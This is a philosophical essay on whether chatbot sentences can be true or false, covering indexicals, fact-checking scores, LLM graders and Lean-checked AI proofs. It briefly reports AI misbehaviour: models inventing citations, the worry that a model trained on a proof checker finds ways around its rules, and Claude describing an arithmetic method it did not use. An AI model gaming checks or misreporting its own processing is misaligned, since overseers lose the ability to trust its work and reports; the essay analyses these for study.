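Russell's verdict seems to fit citations better than Strawson's. Someone who mentions the king of France usually takes it for granted that France has a king, whereas people cite a source partly to tell readers that it exists and where to find it. If a lawyer cited an invented case, a judge would naturally say that the citation was false. That usage is not conclusive evidence, because people also call banknotes and passports false, and those do not have truth values.

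The verdict can also depend on what the citation is about. If "Smith (2019) showed that coffee improves memory" is about a real researcher named Smith, and means that she showed this in 2019, it is false even on Strawson's account, because the name refers to her and she didn't show this. The nonexistent paper that Tay discusses was attributed to real people, so a sentence about what they showed in it could be false in the same way. If Smith did publish such a paper, but in 2018, most readers would take the citation to refer to that paper, with the wrong year. We can ask a human writer which paper she had in mind, but with a model we may have to judge by how closely the details match a real paper, and sometimes no paper will match closely enough.

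Russell replied to Strawson that whether to use the word "false" for such sentences is "purely a verbal question" (quoted in Tensmeyer, *Truth and Logical Structure in Strawson's Early Work*). Neither philosopher would call the sentence about Smith's nonexistent paper true. A reader who establishes that the paper doesn't exist can therefore reject the sentence without finding out whether a chatbot or a careless student made it up.

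## Pronouns, "here", "now" and "I"

The sentence "I am ill" has no truth value until a context supplies a speaker and a time, so a patient can say it truly while her doctor says it falsely. Words such as "she", "here" and "tall", which are common in ordinary conversation, also need context to complete their meaning. If only a speaker's intentions can supply what is missing, much of what a chatbot outputs has no truth value, even if the names in it refer to something.

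Words such as "I", "you", "she" and "now" are called indexicals. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals* explains, Kaplan gave each of them two sorts of meaning. Its character is a standing rule that stays the same on every occasion, and its content is what it contributes on a particular one. The character of "I" is the rule that it refers to the agent of the context. Character and context together give a content, and content and world together give a truth value:

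character + context → content

content + world → truth value

In a context with agent a and time t, the content of "I am ill" is the proposition that a is ill at t, which is true if a is in fact ill at t. "You" likewise has one meaning but can have any number of contents, whereas an ambiguous word like "bat" has a few fixed meanings.

Kaplan also separated pure indexicals from true demonstratives. "Tomorrow" is a pure indexical, because it refers to the day after the day of the context, whatever day the speaker has in mind. "She" and "that" are true demonstratives, and something more is needed to determine what they refer to. Kaplan at first emphasised pointing gestures, but later gave that role to the speaker's intention to point at a particular thing.

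Some facts about a sentence's origin can matter even when a person wrote it. Someone who finds an unsigned note on the fridge that reads "I ate your yoghurt" has to know who wrote it, but not how the writer came to write it, before she can tell whether it is true. For a language model, it matters whether public facts like these provide all the context needed to judge its sentence, or whether some of that context has to come from a speaker's mind.

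### Red glasses and a tall boy

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that what a pronoun refers to often has to depend on the speaker's mind. One of their examples is "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." "She" could be either woman, and so could "her", which makes four readings. Most people will assume that Maya was wearing her own glasses. But if we already know that Sita needs her red glasses to see distant things reliably, we can easily read the second sentence as being about Sita. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that only the speaker's intentions could make one of these readings correct. On their view, if a model without intentions produced these sentences, no reading would be the correct one, and the output would strictly be meaningless.

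Their other example is "Malik is quite tall", said by Sita about a boy she babysits. Malik is five years old and 130 cm tall. The average height for boys his age is 102 to 109 cm, according to figures that Hattiangadi and Schoubye took from ChatGPT. Sita's remark is true if she is comparing Malik with other five-year-old boys, and false if she is comparing him with people in general. Again they hold that her intention determines which comparison applies.

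Hattiangadi and Schoubye add in passing that they assume the model is not relying on an earlier prompt from the user. This exception is large, because nearly everything a chatbot outputs follows a prompt. If a parent types "Is Malik tall for a five-year-old?" and the chatbot replies "Malik is quite tall", the comparison with other five-year-olds comes from the question. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that the parent's intention set the comparison, but then the model would not need an intention of its own.

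The examples also don't justify a verdict as strong as "meaningless". If both women had left their glasses at home, "She was wearing her red glasses" would be false on all four readings, and a reader could reject it without choosing one. An unsettled pronoun leaves a sentence without a definite truth value only when some of the sentence's readings are true and others false.

### Rules in place of intentions

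Stone and Stojnić hold that the rules of the language determine what a pronoun refers to, whether a person or a chatbot uses it. Each new word updates a record of the conversation, which includes a list of people and things ranked by prominence. "She" refers to the highest-ranked individual female on the list. Grammatical position and stress can change the ranking. So can pointing gestures, which Stone and Stojnić count as part of language because they vary arbitrarily from one language to another, as words do.

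The ranking also depends on coherence relations, the connections that make a series of sentences more than a list. "John took a train from Paris to Istanbul. He has family there" makes sense because the second sentence explains the first. If the second sentence is "He likes spinach", readers look for an explanation and can't find one.

"Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him" can have either of two coherence relations. If the relation is Result, Liz was reacting to what Phil did, and "him" refers to Phil. If it is Parallel, the sentence compares what two people did to the same man, and "him" refers to Stanley, because "Stanley" is the object of the first clause just as "him" is the object of the second.

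An intentionalist could accept all this and say that coherence is only a clue to what the speaker has in mind. Stone and Stojnić reply with an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Thatcher is the only woman in the sentence, and it would make sense to say that Bush worships her, so readers looking for the most plausible intention should settle on Thatcher at once. Kehler reports that people instead find the sentence odd, as if the speaker had mistakenly called Reagan "her". According to Stone and Stojnić, it still seems odd in this way even if the speaker immediately explains that she meant Thatcher. They conclude that, under Parallel, a rule ties "her" to the object of the first half, whatever the speaker intended.

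The example is less decisive for text on a screen. Stone and Stojnić grant that stressing "her" makes the sentence acceptable and lets the word refer to Thatcher, though they think the relation is then no longer Parallel. Writing usually doesn't mark stress, so a reader can supply it and find nothing wrong.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several other objections. In a 2025 paper, Dowell accepts that the sentence about Phil has two readings, but argues that building a coherence relation into each does not explain how an audience knows which one it is hearing. If the audience has to work out what the speaker was thinking, the dispute about intentions returns. Relying on intentions also causes problems. A speaker who says "he" may intend to talk about Joe and also about the man she is looking at, without realising that the man is not Joe, so her intentions pick out two different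 people. Some philosophers suspect that no single mechanism determines what demonstratives refer to.

### Whether a user's question can settle it

Dowell's objection is about how hearers interpret a sentence, but a similar problem arises about what a chatbot has output. On the rule-based account, the string about Phil and Stanley could be either of two sentences, one with Result and one with Parallel, and something has to make it one or the other. Stone and Stojnić could say that the network selects a coherence relation much as it selects a word. But the studies they cite on what networks select are about word senses and grammar, not relations between sentences.

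The user's question is easier to examine. If she asked "What did people do to Stanley?", the reply compares two actions, so the relation is Parallel and "him" is Stanley. If she asked "What did Phil do, and how did Liz react?", the relation is Result and "him" is Phil. Similarly, in the sentences about the red glasses, "she" is Sita after "How did Sita manage to recognise Maya from so far away?" and Maya after "What did Maya look like?" Stone and Stojnić regard the connection between questions and answers as central to how conversations are organised. On their view, the question therefore helps fix the reference, and anyone with the transcript can work out who the pronoun refers to.

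Some questions, such as "What happened at the party?", fit both readings of the sentence about Phil. If Liz poked Phil but left Stanley alone, the reply is true on one reading and false on the other, and nothing in the transcript settles which reading is right. We could ask a human witness whom she meant. We can ask a chatbot too, but it is doubtful whether its answer would report a fact about the earlier sentence or just choose a reading afterwards. A reply that is ambiguous in this way has no definite truth value until someone rewords it.

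The transcript on the user's screen may also be incomplete. Developers commonly add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model processes before the conversation and that users often can't see. If those instructions mentioned a woman, "she" in a reply could refer to someone the reader has never heard of. To judge whether the reply is true, the reader would then need to know more about how it was produced, but still nothing about the network's calculations.

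Stone and Stojnić also consider what would follow if a chatbot's pronouns did not refer at all. In a conversation with the writer Amanda Guinzburg, ChatGPT said it had not mentioned certain references in her essay "because I never saw them". Developers who thought "them" referred to nothing could make the system repeat the full phrase, "specific references like Madonna or Instagram", instead. Stone and Stojnić point out that the reply would be longer and more confusing but no better. If pronouns needed intentions to refer and nouns did not, this small change would turn a string without a truth value into a statement, which is hard to believe.

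### "I am not here now"

Baggio and Murphy doubt that the outputs of language models can properly use "here" and "now". They ask where a language model is located. In their view, neither the model nor any character it simulates occupies the kind of space that would give "here" a suitable referent.

Philosophers had already met a similar problem with recorded messages. Sidelle (1991) observes in *The Answering Machine Paradox* that nearly everyone takes "I", "here" and "now" to refer to the speaker, place and time of the utterance. It seems to follow that "I am here now" is true whenever anyone says it, even though the speaker could have been somewhere else. "I am not here now" should then always be false. Yet people record this sentence on answering machines, and callers learn from it that nobody is at home.

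Connolly (2017), in *I'm Here Now, But I Won't Be Here When You Get This Message*, keeps Kaplan's rules and denies that the recorded sentence is literally true. On this account, callers are meant to make believe that the message's owner is speaking at the other end of the line, and the message conveys the truth through this pretence. *Shifty Characters* proposes instead that the rules for "I", "here" and "now" change when people use certain kinds of recording technology.

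Words like "now" and "here" sometimes refer to the time or place of writing and sometimes to the time or place of reading, as examples in *On Detonating* (Radulescu 2025) show. In a note on an office door that reads "I'm not in right now", "now" refers to the time at which each visitor reads it. On a postcard from Venice that reads "I wish you were here", "here" refers to Venice, not to the place where the card arrives. If someone recorded a message to be played after her death that began "Today you all received a phone call", "today" would refer to the day her relatives heard it.

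Radulescu's solution is that each use of "now" comes with a condition, and the word refers to the time at which the condition is met. He compares the conditions to different ways of setting off a bomb. For "The sun is now finally out" on a postcard, the condition is met at the time of writing, like a bomb with a very short fuse, but for the note on the door it is met when someone reads the note. "You" can work in a similar way. On a billboard that reads "Jesus loves you", it refers to whoever is reading the sign.

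Radulescu believes that speakers choose the condition by their intentions, from a list that every competent speaker knows, but he doesn't argue for this claim and the rest of his view doesn't depend on it. If intentions are not required, an established practice could fix the condition for a whole type of message. Stone and Stojnić mention a bank's form letter, in which "you" refers to each customer who receives it, even though the people who designed the system have never met that customer. The comparison with chatbots is imperfect because nobody chose the wording of a chatbot's reply, whereas someone at the bank chose the letter's. But the practice of reading "you" as the recipient does not seem to depend on how the bank composed the letter.

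In a chat, it is natural to take "now" as the time of the reply. Suppose a chatbot outputs "The bridge is closed now" because its training text, collected a year earlier, included reports of the closure. If the bridge had reopened by the time of the reply, the sentence is false. The age of the training text explains the mistake, but it does not make "now" refer to last year. Someone who rereads the conversation months later should also judge the sentence by the date of the reply.

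Baggio and Murphy's objection is stronger for "here". The obvious candidate for a chatbot's location is where the program is running, but a single conversation may run in several places. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) repeat an example in which a service handles one step of a conversation in New York, the next in Texas and the third in California. If "here" referred to wherever the computers were, "It is raining here" might not be about any one place.

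But most uses of "here" in a chat don't depend on where the chatbot is. If a user writes that she has arrived in Madrid and asks whether the water here is safe, the reply "The water here is safe" is about Madrid, because "here" takes its reference from her question. In "The mistake here is in the third line", the word refers to part of a text. The objection therefore applies only to sentences whose truth depends on where the chatbot is.

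### What "I" could refer to

Applying Kaplan's rule for "I" to a chatbot requires deciding what counts as the agent. The answer may not be obvious even for people. *The Polysemy of "I"* (2026) argues that a first-person thought could be anchored to whoever has the thought, to an agent, to a perceiver or to a body. A chatbot has more candidates, and in practice they can be separate things. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (Shanahan, 2025) describes several of them and notes that a chatbot's "I" can refer to something whether or not that thing is conscious.

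One candidate is the model, meaning the network's design together with its trained weights. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects it as an answer to the question in the title of his paper *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). Beckmann and Butlin summarise his reasons: a model is an abstract object that need not be running anywhere, it does not change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies so much between conversations that no coherent description fits all of it.

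A piece of hardware does exist at a definite place and time. But if "I" referred to the hardware, its referent could change several times in a single reply, because one conversation may move between many machines. Two users could also be talking to the same "I" without knowing it, because one machine may process many conversations at once.

Another candidate is what Chalmers calls a virtual instance, the model as it takes part in one conversation, on whatever hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* repeats his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which also runs on computers around the world. But a service may switch models during a conversation, for example from a standard model to one designed for longer reasoning, and that would replace one virtual instance with another. Chalmers therefore prefers the thread, a series of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation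 from the one before.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that anything lasts through the conversation in the way a person does. He argues that successive steps have only the transcript and the similarity of the weights to connect them, which is too little. Beckmann and Butlin answer that the connections are much richer. When a network processes a token, it stores intermediate results, and the attention procedure draws on these when the network processes later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a model with 80 layers and 8 sets of stored results in each, the prediction at the 101st token draws on

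8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000

separate connections to the previous 100 tokens, and each connection carries 128 numbers. Beckmann and Butlin take this to support the virtual instance over the thread. A new model would presumably have to process the transcript again with its own weights, so the stored results would not carry over.

This dispute is about which things, if any, have minds. It need not settle what "I" refers to, since "I" could refer to a thread even if Birch is right that there is no lasting subject. Similarly, an orchestra can announce "We have never played this piece before" even though some of its members joined last week, and we can check whether the announcement is true without a theory of group minds.

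"I" might also refer to a character the model is playing. Shanahan compares a language model to an actor improvising on stage. The default part is a helpful assistant, but users can prompt the model to play many others. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) adds that the model refines the role as the conversation goes on. When an actor playing Hamlet calls himself a prince, this is true of Hamlet in the story but false of the actor. Shanahan thinks a model is less committed to a single character than an actor is, because at any point it maintains a range of possible characters that would continue the conversation differently.

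Beckmann and Butlin give characters a larger role because recent experiments have found directions in a network's activity that correspond to stable personas. They treat two kinds of persona as serious candidates for a mind, one belonging to a single conversation and one to the model as a whole.

The remaining candidate for what "I" refers to is the company. Stone and Stojnić cite proposals that older text-generating systems speak on behalf of the people who design and run them. This fits "we" better than "I". If an airline's chatbot outputs "We will refund your ticket", "we" naturally refers to the airline, which partly answers Baggio and Murphy's question of who "us" could be in a machine's output. But "I am a language model" would be false if "I" referred to the company that built the model.

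### "I have never discussed this before"

Suppose a user opens a new conversation and asks about Gödel's proof, and the reply includes the sentence "I have never discussed this before". "This" refers to the proof, which her question introduced. Many other people have already discussed it with the same model.

In a variant of this case, the user discusses the proof at the start of the conversation, and the service then switches to another model, which other people have also used to discuss the proof. After the switch, the chatbot outputs the same sentence.

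| What "I" refers to | New conversation | After a change of model |
|---|---|---|
| The model | False | False |
| The hardware | Depends on its other conversations | Depends on its other conversations |
| The virtual instance | True | True |
| The thread | True | False |
| The assistant character in all conversations | False | False |
| A character confined to this conversation | True | False, if the character continues |
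| The company | False, if its staff have discussed the proof | False, if its staff have discussed the proof |

Some chatbots also save information from one conversation to use in later ones. If a thread includes all the conversations linked by this memory, the sentence could be false in a new conversation because the user discussed the proof last week.

Shanahan argues that we don't have to choose one referent of "I" for every occasion. If a chatbot outputs "I am still learning, and our interaction will help me to improve", "I" has to refer to something beyond the conversation, because any improvement would come from later training. But if a user objects to a chatbot's statement by quoting something from a conversation in another window, the chatbot might reasonably deny having said it. "I" would then refer to something confined to the present conversation. Shanahan does not think there is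 a hidden fact about what "I" really refers to in these cases. Beckmann and Butlin report that Jones and colleagues argued similarly in 2026 that language models can be counted at different levels in different contexts.

The question before the sentence can therefore help, as it did with "him" and "tall". If the user asked "Have we talked about this before?", she wanted to know about this conversation, and "I have never discussed this before" is true if the conversation is new. If she asked "Do other people ask you about this?", she wanted to know about other conversations, and the sentence is false. If she asked neither, the sentence may have no definite truth value.

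Many sentences with "I" do not raise this problem, because their truth does not depend on which candidate "I" refers to. "I am not a human being" is true if "I" refers to the model, the hardware, the virtual instance, the thread or the company, and false only if it refers to a human character that the model is playing.

To check "I have never discussed this before", a reader may need to know more than the meaning of the words and the history of logic. If "I" refers to the thread, she needs the whole transcript. If it refers to the virtual instance, she also needs to know whether the service switched models, which her screen may not show. If it refers to the model, she needs records of other people's conversations. Like the identity of whoever left the note on the fridge, these are facts about the sentence's source, namely which system produced it and what that system had produced before.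 She can establish all of them without knowing how the network calculated its reply.

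## How claims are checked without looking inside the model

Researchers usually measure a chatbot's accuracy from its text alone. They compare an answer with an encyclopedia or search results and count how much of it is right. A program can check a mathematical proof line by line, regardless of who or what wrote it. If these methods work, people can judge at least some of a model's output without knowing anything about its network. But someone first has to decide what the text means, and neither method can fully check that decision.

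### Splitting an answer into claims

Most long answers contain both true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole answer would not be very informative. Min and colleagues therefore proposed in *FActScore* (2023) to score an answer one claim at a time. They divide it into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and check each of these against a source such as Wikipedia. The checker also has to replace pronouns with names, because nobody can look up "He taught in Turin" without knowing who "he" is. An answer's factual precision is the share of its claims that the source supports:

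factual precision = supported claims / all claims

A model's score is the average precision of its answers, leaving out any prompts it declines to answer.

Suppose a user asks about Peano and the chatbot outputs this paragraph: "Giuseppe Peano was an Italian mathematician. He was born in 1858 and taught in Turin. In 1900 he met Bertrand Russell in Paris. He later won the Nobel Prize in Literature. Peano published axioms for arithmetic and proved that arithmetic is incomplete." A checker could divide it into eight claims:

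| Claim | If Peano is the one who "later won" | If Russell is the one who "later won" |
|---|---|---|
| Peano was Italian | supported | supported |
| Peano was a mathematician | supported | supported |
| Peano was born in 1858 | supported | supported |
| Peano taught in Turin | supported | supported |
| Peano met Russell in Paris in 1900 | supported | supported |
| He later won the Nobel Prize in Literature | not supported | supported |
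| Peano published axioms for arithmetic | supported | supported |
| Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete | not supported | not supported |
| Factual precision | 6/8 = 75% | 7/8 = 87.5% |

Grammatically, "he" is more likely to mean Peano, the subject of the previous sentence. Anyone who knows that Russell won the prize in 1950 will be inclined to read it as Russell. But a checker who always chose the true reading would never catch this kind of mistake, because they would be using the facts to decide which claim to test. A rule for pronouns or the user's question might settle who "he" is. If neither does, two checkers could agree on every fact about both men and still give scores 12.5 percentage points apart.

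The score also depends on where the checker divides the text. If the checker counted "Peano was an Italian mathematician" as one claim and read "he" as Peano, the source would support five of seven claims, or 71%.

*OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the method: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, every claim is equally important, and the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap. The second assumption is easy to doubt, since the false claim about incompleteness lowers the score only as much as a wrong birth year would. Precision also ignores omissions, so a chatbot that output only "Peano was Italian" would score 100%. *Beyond Precision* (2026) proposes to also measure recall, the share of the facts belonging in an answer that it includes, and to take importance into account.

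A source can support a false claim because the source is wrong, or fail to support a true one because it leaves the subject out, so the choice of source matters. *Beyond Precision* checks 183 biographies against Wikipedia, but uses Google Search for LongFact, a collection of 2,280 prompts that call for long answers on 38 topics.

This method assumes that the answer makes claims and that "Peano" refers to Peano. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny both, but they could use the same method. They would say that the checker was testing what a competent speaker would have claimed with the same words, and they would get the same 75%. The success of fact-checking therefore shows that people can usually agree on what to look up, but not that a model's output has a meaning of its own.

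### How often the graders are wrong

Checking claims by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers often have another language model do the grading. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes one such test, Grounding v2. Each prompt combines a long document with a human-written request, such as to summarise or rewrite it, and an instruction to use only that document. Judge models then decide whether each reply is consistent with the document. Like factual precision, this test measures whether a source supports the text, which may still be false.

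Grounding v2 compared possible judges on 320 private examples, about 80% of which belong to the same class. A judge that put every example in that class would be right about 80% of the time, so even fairly high accuracy on such a set can be weak evidence that a judge is good.

*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports how often one judge was right. On a sample of 500 claims, its accuracy was 92% for short answers and 94% for long ones. If the errors on long answers were equally common in both directions, a model with a true precision of 75% would receive a score of

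0.75 × 0.94 + 0.25 × 0.06 = 0.72

Three points may not matter much when comparing models, but errors matter more when judging a single answer. If each label had an independent 6% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong label among eight claims would be 1 − 0.94⁸, or about 39%.

Other researchers have compared model graders with people. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two people independently labelled 400 short answers that Gemini-2.5-Flash had already graded. They saw a reference answer to each question but not the model's label. The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa,

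κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of answers on which two graders agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa between the model and the two people was 0.97 and 0.93. The model had marked half of the sampled answers correct, so chance agreement would be about one half, and a kappa of 0.93 means that the graders agreed on 96 or 97 answers in every 100.

Agreement was highest on mathematics questions and lowest on HotpotQA, a set of general knowledge questions, where kappa between the two people was 0.85. The study attributes the lower agreement to ambiguous reference answers. If that is right, the two people disagreed about whether an answer meant the same thing as the reference answer, and more facts would not have settled their disagreements.

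Graders also seem to disagree most about borderline answers. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compared a grader based on Gemini-2.5-Pro with one based on GPT-5 on 4,160 answers. They gave different labels to about 75. In most of these cases, Gemini labeled the answer partly correct or put it in a category for other cases, while GPT-5 gave a definite verdict. Two models can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than a model's agreement with people.

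*MAD-Fact* (2025) tested models on LongFact and found that larger and newer ones generally did better. Most of the newer models beat GPT-3.5-Turbo, but models that were strong in reasoning or coding did not always rank high. On LongHalluQA, a test of long answers in Chinese, the top three were the Chinese models QwQ-32B, Doubao-1.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The automatic scores correlated with human ratings at 0.70 (p = 0.036). Those figures imply fewer than a dozen pairs of scores, so the evidence that the ranking matches human judgment is fairly weak.

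### Proofs that a program can check

Graders of factual claims have to interpret ordinary language. Proof checkers avoid this by working in a formal language with exact rules. The best-known proof checker is Lean, a programming language in which people write mathematical definitions, statements and proofs. *Eureka* (2026) explains that a central part of Lean, called the kernel, checks a proof step by step against the stated theorem. For instance, a proof of "A and B" has to contain a proof of A and a proof of B. The kernel works from the statement, the proof, and the definitions and axioms they rely on. It has no information about who wrote the proof, so identical proofs by a student and a neural network get the same result.

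On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof by Claude of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had made in the 1970s. OpenAI released its own AI-written proof a few hours later. The conjecture is about two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, they are

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

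For an n × n table, both add up products of n entries, with one entry from each row and each column. The only difference is that the determinant gives some of the products a minus sign. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) how much this matters. The number of additions and multiplications needed for the determinant grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Claude proved that for the permanent it grows at least as fast as

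2^(c · (log n)^(4/3)) = n^(c · (log n)^(1/3))

for some positive constant c, with logarithms to base 2. The exponent on the right keeps growing with n, so the number eventually exceeds any fixed power of n. OpenAI's proof gives a similar bound with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long and lists no human author, according to 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. About 73,000 lines of Lean accompany it, and OpenAI's proof comes with 440,000. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) says in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the Lean files certify the proofs well beyond the standard mathematicians normally demand of a journal article. This checking didn't require anyone to know how either company's model found its argument. A language model can therefore produce a true sentence, such as "The permanent has no circuits of polynomial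 size", with a proof that anyone with a suitable computer can check.

The checker itself can have faults. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a bug in the proof checker Lean. Stable versions up to 4.33.1 accepted a very short, bogus proof of a theorem that had taken mathematicians centuries to prove. The developers have since patched the bug.

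People can also leave gaps in a proof with a placeholder called "sorry", or add an unproved axiom. *Eureka* describes a service that guards against this with a tool called Comparator. Before the service returns a proof, Comparator rebuilds the original statement in a fresh project, confirms that nobody has altered it, rejects placeholders and non-standard axioms, and rechecks the proof with the kernel. Using an open-weight model to search for proofs, the service proved 670 of the 672 competition problems in PutnamBench.

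A model trained to produce whatever the checker accepts may be more likely than a mathematician to find a way around the rules. That is a reason to run such tests on AI-written files in particular, but the tests examine only the file, not the network.

### Whether the formal statement is the right one

Lean can check that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but not that this statement matches the one in the English paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean as a statement about all natural numbers. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, even though Lean accepts it as well-formed.

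Lean's definitions fix what ℕ means, whoever types it, so what the author had in mind doesn't affect whether the statement is true. A mathematician who thought that ℕ began at 1 would still have written a false statement, much as the quiz contestant said something false about rats. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the definitions fix the symbol's meaning only because people intended to adopt them. But the person or model that wrote the file need not be among those people.

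Someone would soon notice the mistake about zero, because it makes the statement false, and a false statement can't be proved unless the checker has a bug. A misstatement that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and nothing seems wrong. A single condition can matter a great deal, as in the theorem about the permanent, which has to exclude number systems where 1 + 1 = 0. In those systems, adding is the same as subtracting, so the permanent equals the determinant and is easy to compute. A reader of the Lean file has to check that the theorem excludes these systems and nothing else.

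For some theorems this takes a lot of work. The Xena post mentions a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, whose statement alone relies on more than 10,000 lines of new code. A system from the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, and the definitions needed to state it take up about 5,600 lines. The post's author knew of nobody who had carefully checked the most difficult of these definitions, and considered the proof by far the strongest evidence that they were right. This is reasonable, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and so impossible to prove. However, the proof would not reveal an error that made the theorem easier to prove.

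Sometimes the Lean code covers less than the paper, as its authors acknowledge. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. According to the Xena post, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and in about 38 of those cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code states only a corollary. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) notes that OpenAI's Lean proof about how fast a famous search problem can be solved gives a slightly weaker bound than the accompanying paper. The sentence "The proof is checked in Lean" can therefore mislead readers when it is true of only some of a paper's theorems.

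In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a version of problem 124 in an online collection of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the collection, commented in Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025) that the proof was correct, but that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. Aristotle had solved the easier one, and its proof apparently did not help with the harder one, which appeared in the original paper and was the version mathematicians cared about.

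The trouble came from how Erdős had stated the problem, not from the translation into Lean. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* reports that Boris Alexeev, the Harmonic mathematician who ran the system, believed the formal statement was faithful to the version on the website and even strengthened it. In a comment quoted on Hacker News, the mathematician Terence Tao explained that Erdős had stated the problem in three papers and left out a key condition in two of them. Without that condition, the answer followed from a known result. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version and miswritten it.

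The mathematician John Baez reports that Aristotle found a trivial proof for problem 480 because the translation of the problem into a formal statement contained an error.

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, show how common this kind of problem can be. They ran an AI system on 700 of Erdős's problems that the collection listed as open. The solutions were in ordinary mathematical English, and a team of mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of them. The mathematicians found 137 to be fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. In the other 50, the system's interpretation of the problem missed his point, which often made the solution trivial. For problem 75, the collection had copied Erdős's words accurately, but his own formulation was flawed.

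In these failures, the proved statements are still true, but they do not answer the question that the person meant to ask. To find out what Erdős meant, a mathematician reads his other papers and considers which version would have been worth asking. Knowing how the network arrived at its proof would not help with this. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes Bloom working out what Erdős meant in this way for many problems as he built the collection.

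Researchers now treat choosing the formal statement as a separate task. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a set of 68 formal conjectures, one author chose the statement that best represented a problem whenever an existing library offered several. The developers of *h1* (2026), a theorem-proving system, had to correct the statements of two conjectures before the system proved them. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers translated into Lean by AI, carries a notice that people still need to check whether the formal statements match the originals.

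### Headlines labelled as AI-generated

Checkers can ignore where a text came from because they have a source or a proof to compare it with. Readers of the news often have neither, and a label that reveals the origin affects their judgment. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 participants in total in the United States and the United Kingdom. In the first, they randomly assigned people to one of five groups. One group saw no labels, another saw a label on every AI-written headline, and a third saw a label on only half of those headlines.

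In the study described in The Swiss Times' *People distrust AI-generated headlines*, participants rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether AI or a person had written them. Participants did not take the label to mean "false", since labelling a headline "False" had an effect three times as large.

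A reader can give true headlines lower ratings when they are labeled as AI-written without being mistaken about what makes a sentence true. Suppose she believes that 80% of headlines by journalists are true but only 70% of headlines by AI are. If she knows nothing else about a headline, she should have less confidence in it when she sees the AI label. She will lower her rating of true and false headlines alike, because she can't tell which are which. The doctor reasons the same way when she asks whether a figure for lead came from an assay.

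Such a reader can still be wrong about how the text was produced. Gilardi suggests that people assume AI wrote the labelled headlines without human supervision. If a journalist checked the text, or a person wrote it and the label is a mistake, the label is a poor reason to doubt it. The doubt may also extend to the news organisation, since Toff and Simon reported in 2025 that some audiences consider news organisations less trustworthy if they disclose that they use AI.

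The ratings don't show whether participants thought a machine's headline could be neither true nor false, since a low accuracy rating could also express ordinary doubt. A better test would let people look up the facts before rating the headline. If they used the label only as evidence, it should stop affecting their ratings once they knew whether the headline was true.

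## Sentences about the model itself

When a printer displays the words "ink low", someone has to look inside it to find out whether they are true, because that is where the ink is. But a customer can understand the words without looking inside, because they get their meaning from the conventions of English, or because the manufacturer chose them as a warning, and not from the cartridge.

A self-report, a sentence in which a model describes its own states, processing or abilities, is like the printer's message. If a chatbot outputs "I worked this out step by step", a reader has to know something about the network's processing to tell whether it did. She would need the same information if a journalist had written "The chatbot worked this out step by step", because both sentences are about the processing, just as Luke's message is about Peano. Whether the processing also helps give the chatbot's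 words their meaning is a separate question, which self-reports don't settle. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the words have no literal meaning, and Stone and Stojnić think they have their ordinary one, but all four could study the same network and agree on what happened in it.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers traced how patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts affect one another, and found that the network works along parallel paths. One path estimates roughly how large the sum is, and another determines its last digit, which has to be 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. Together they give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the method that schools teach, in which you add the 6 and the 9, write down the 5 and carry the 1. The researchers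 suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

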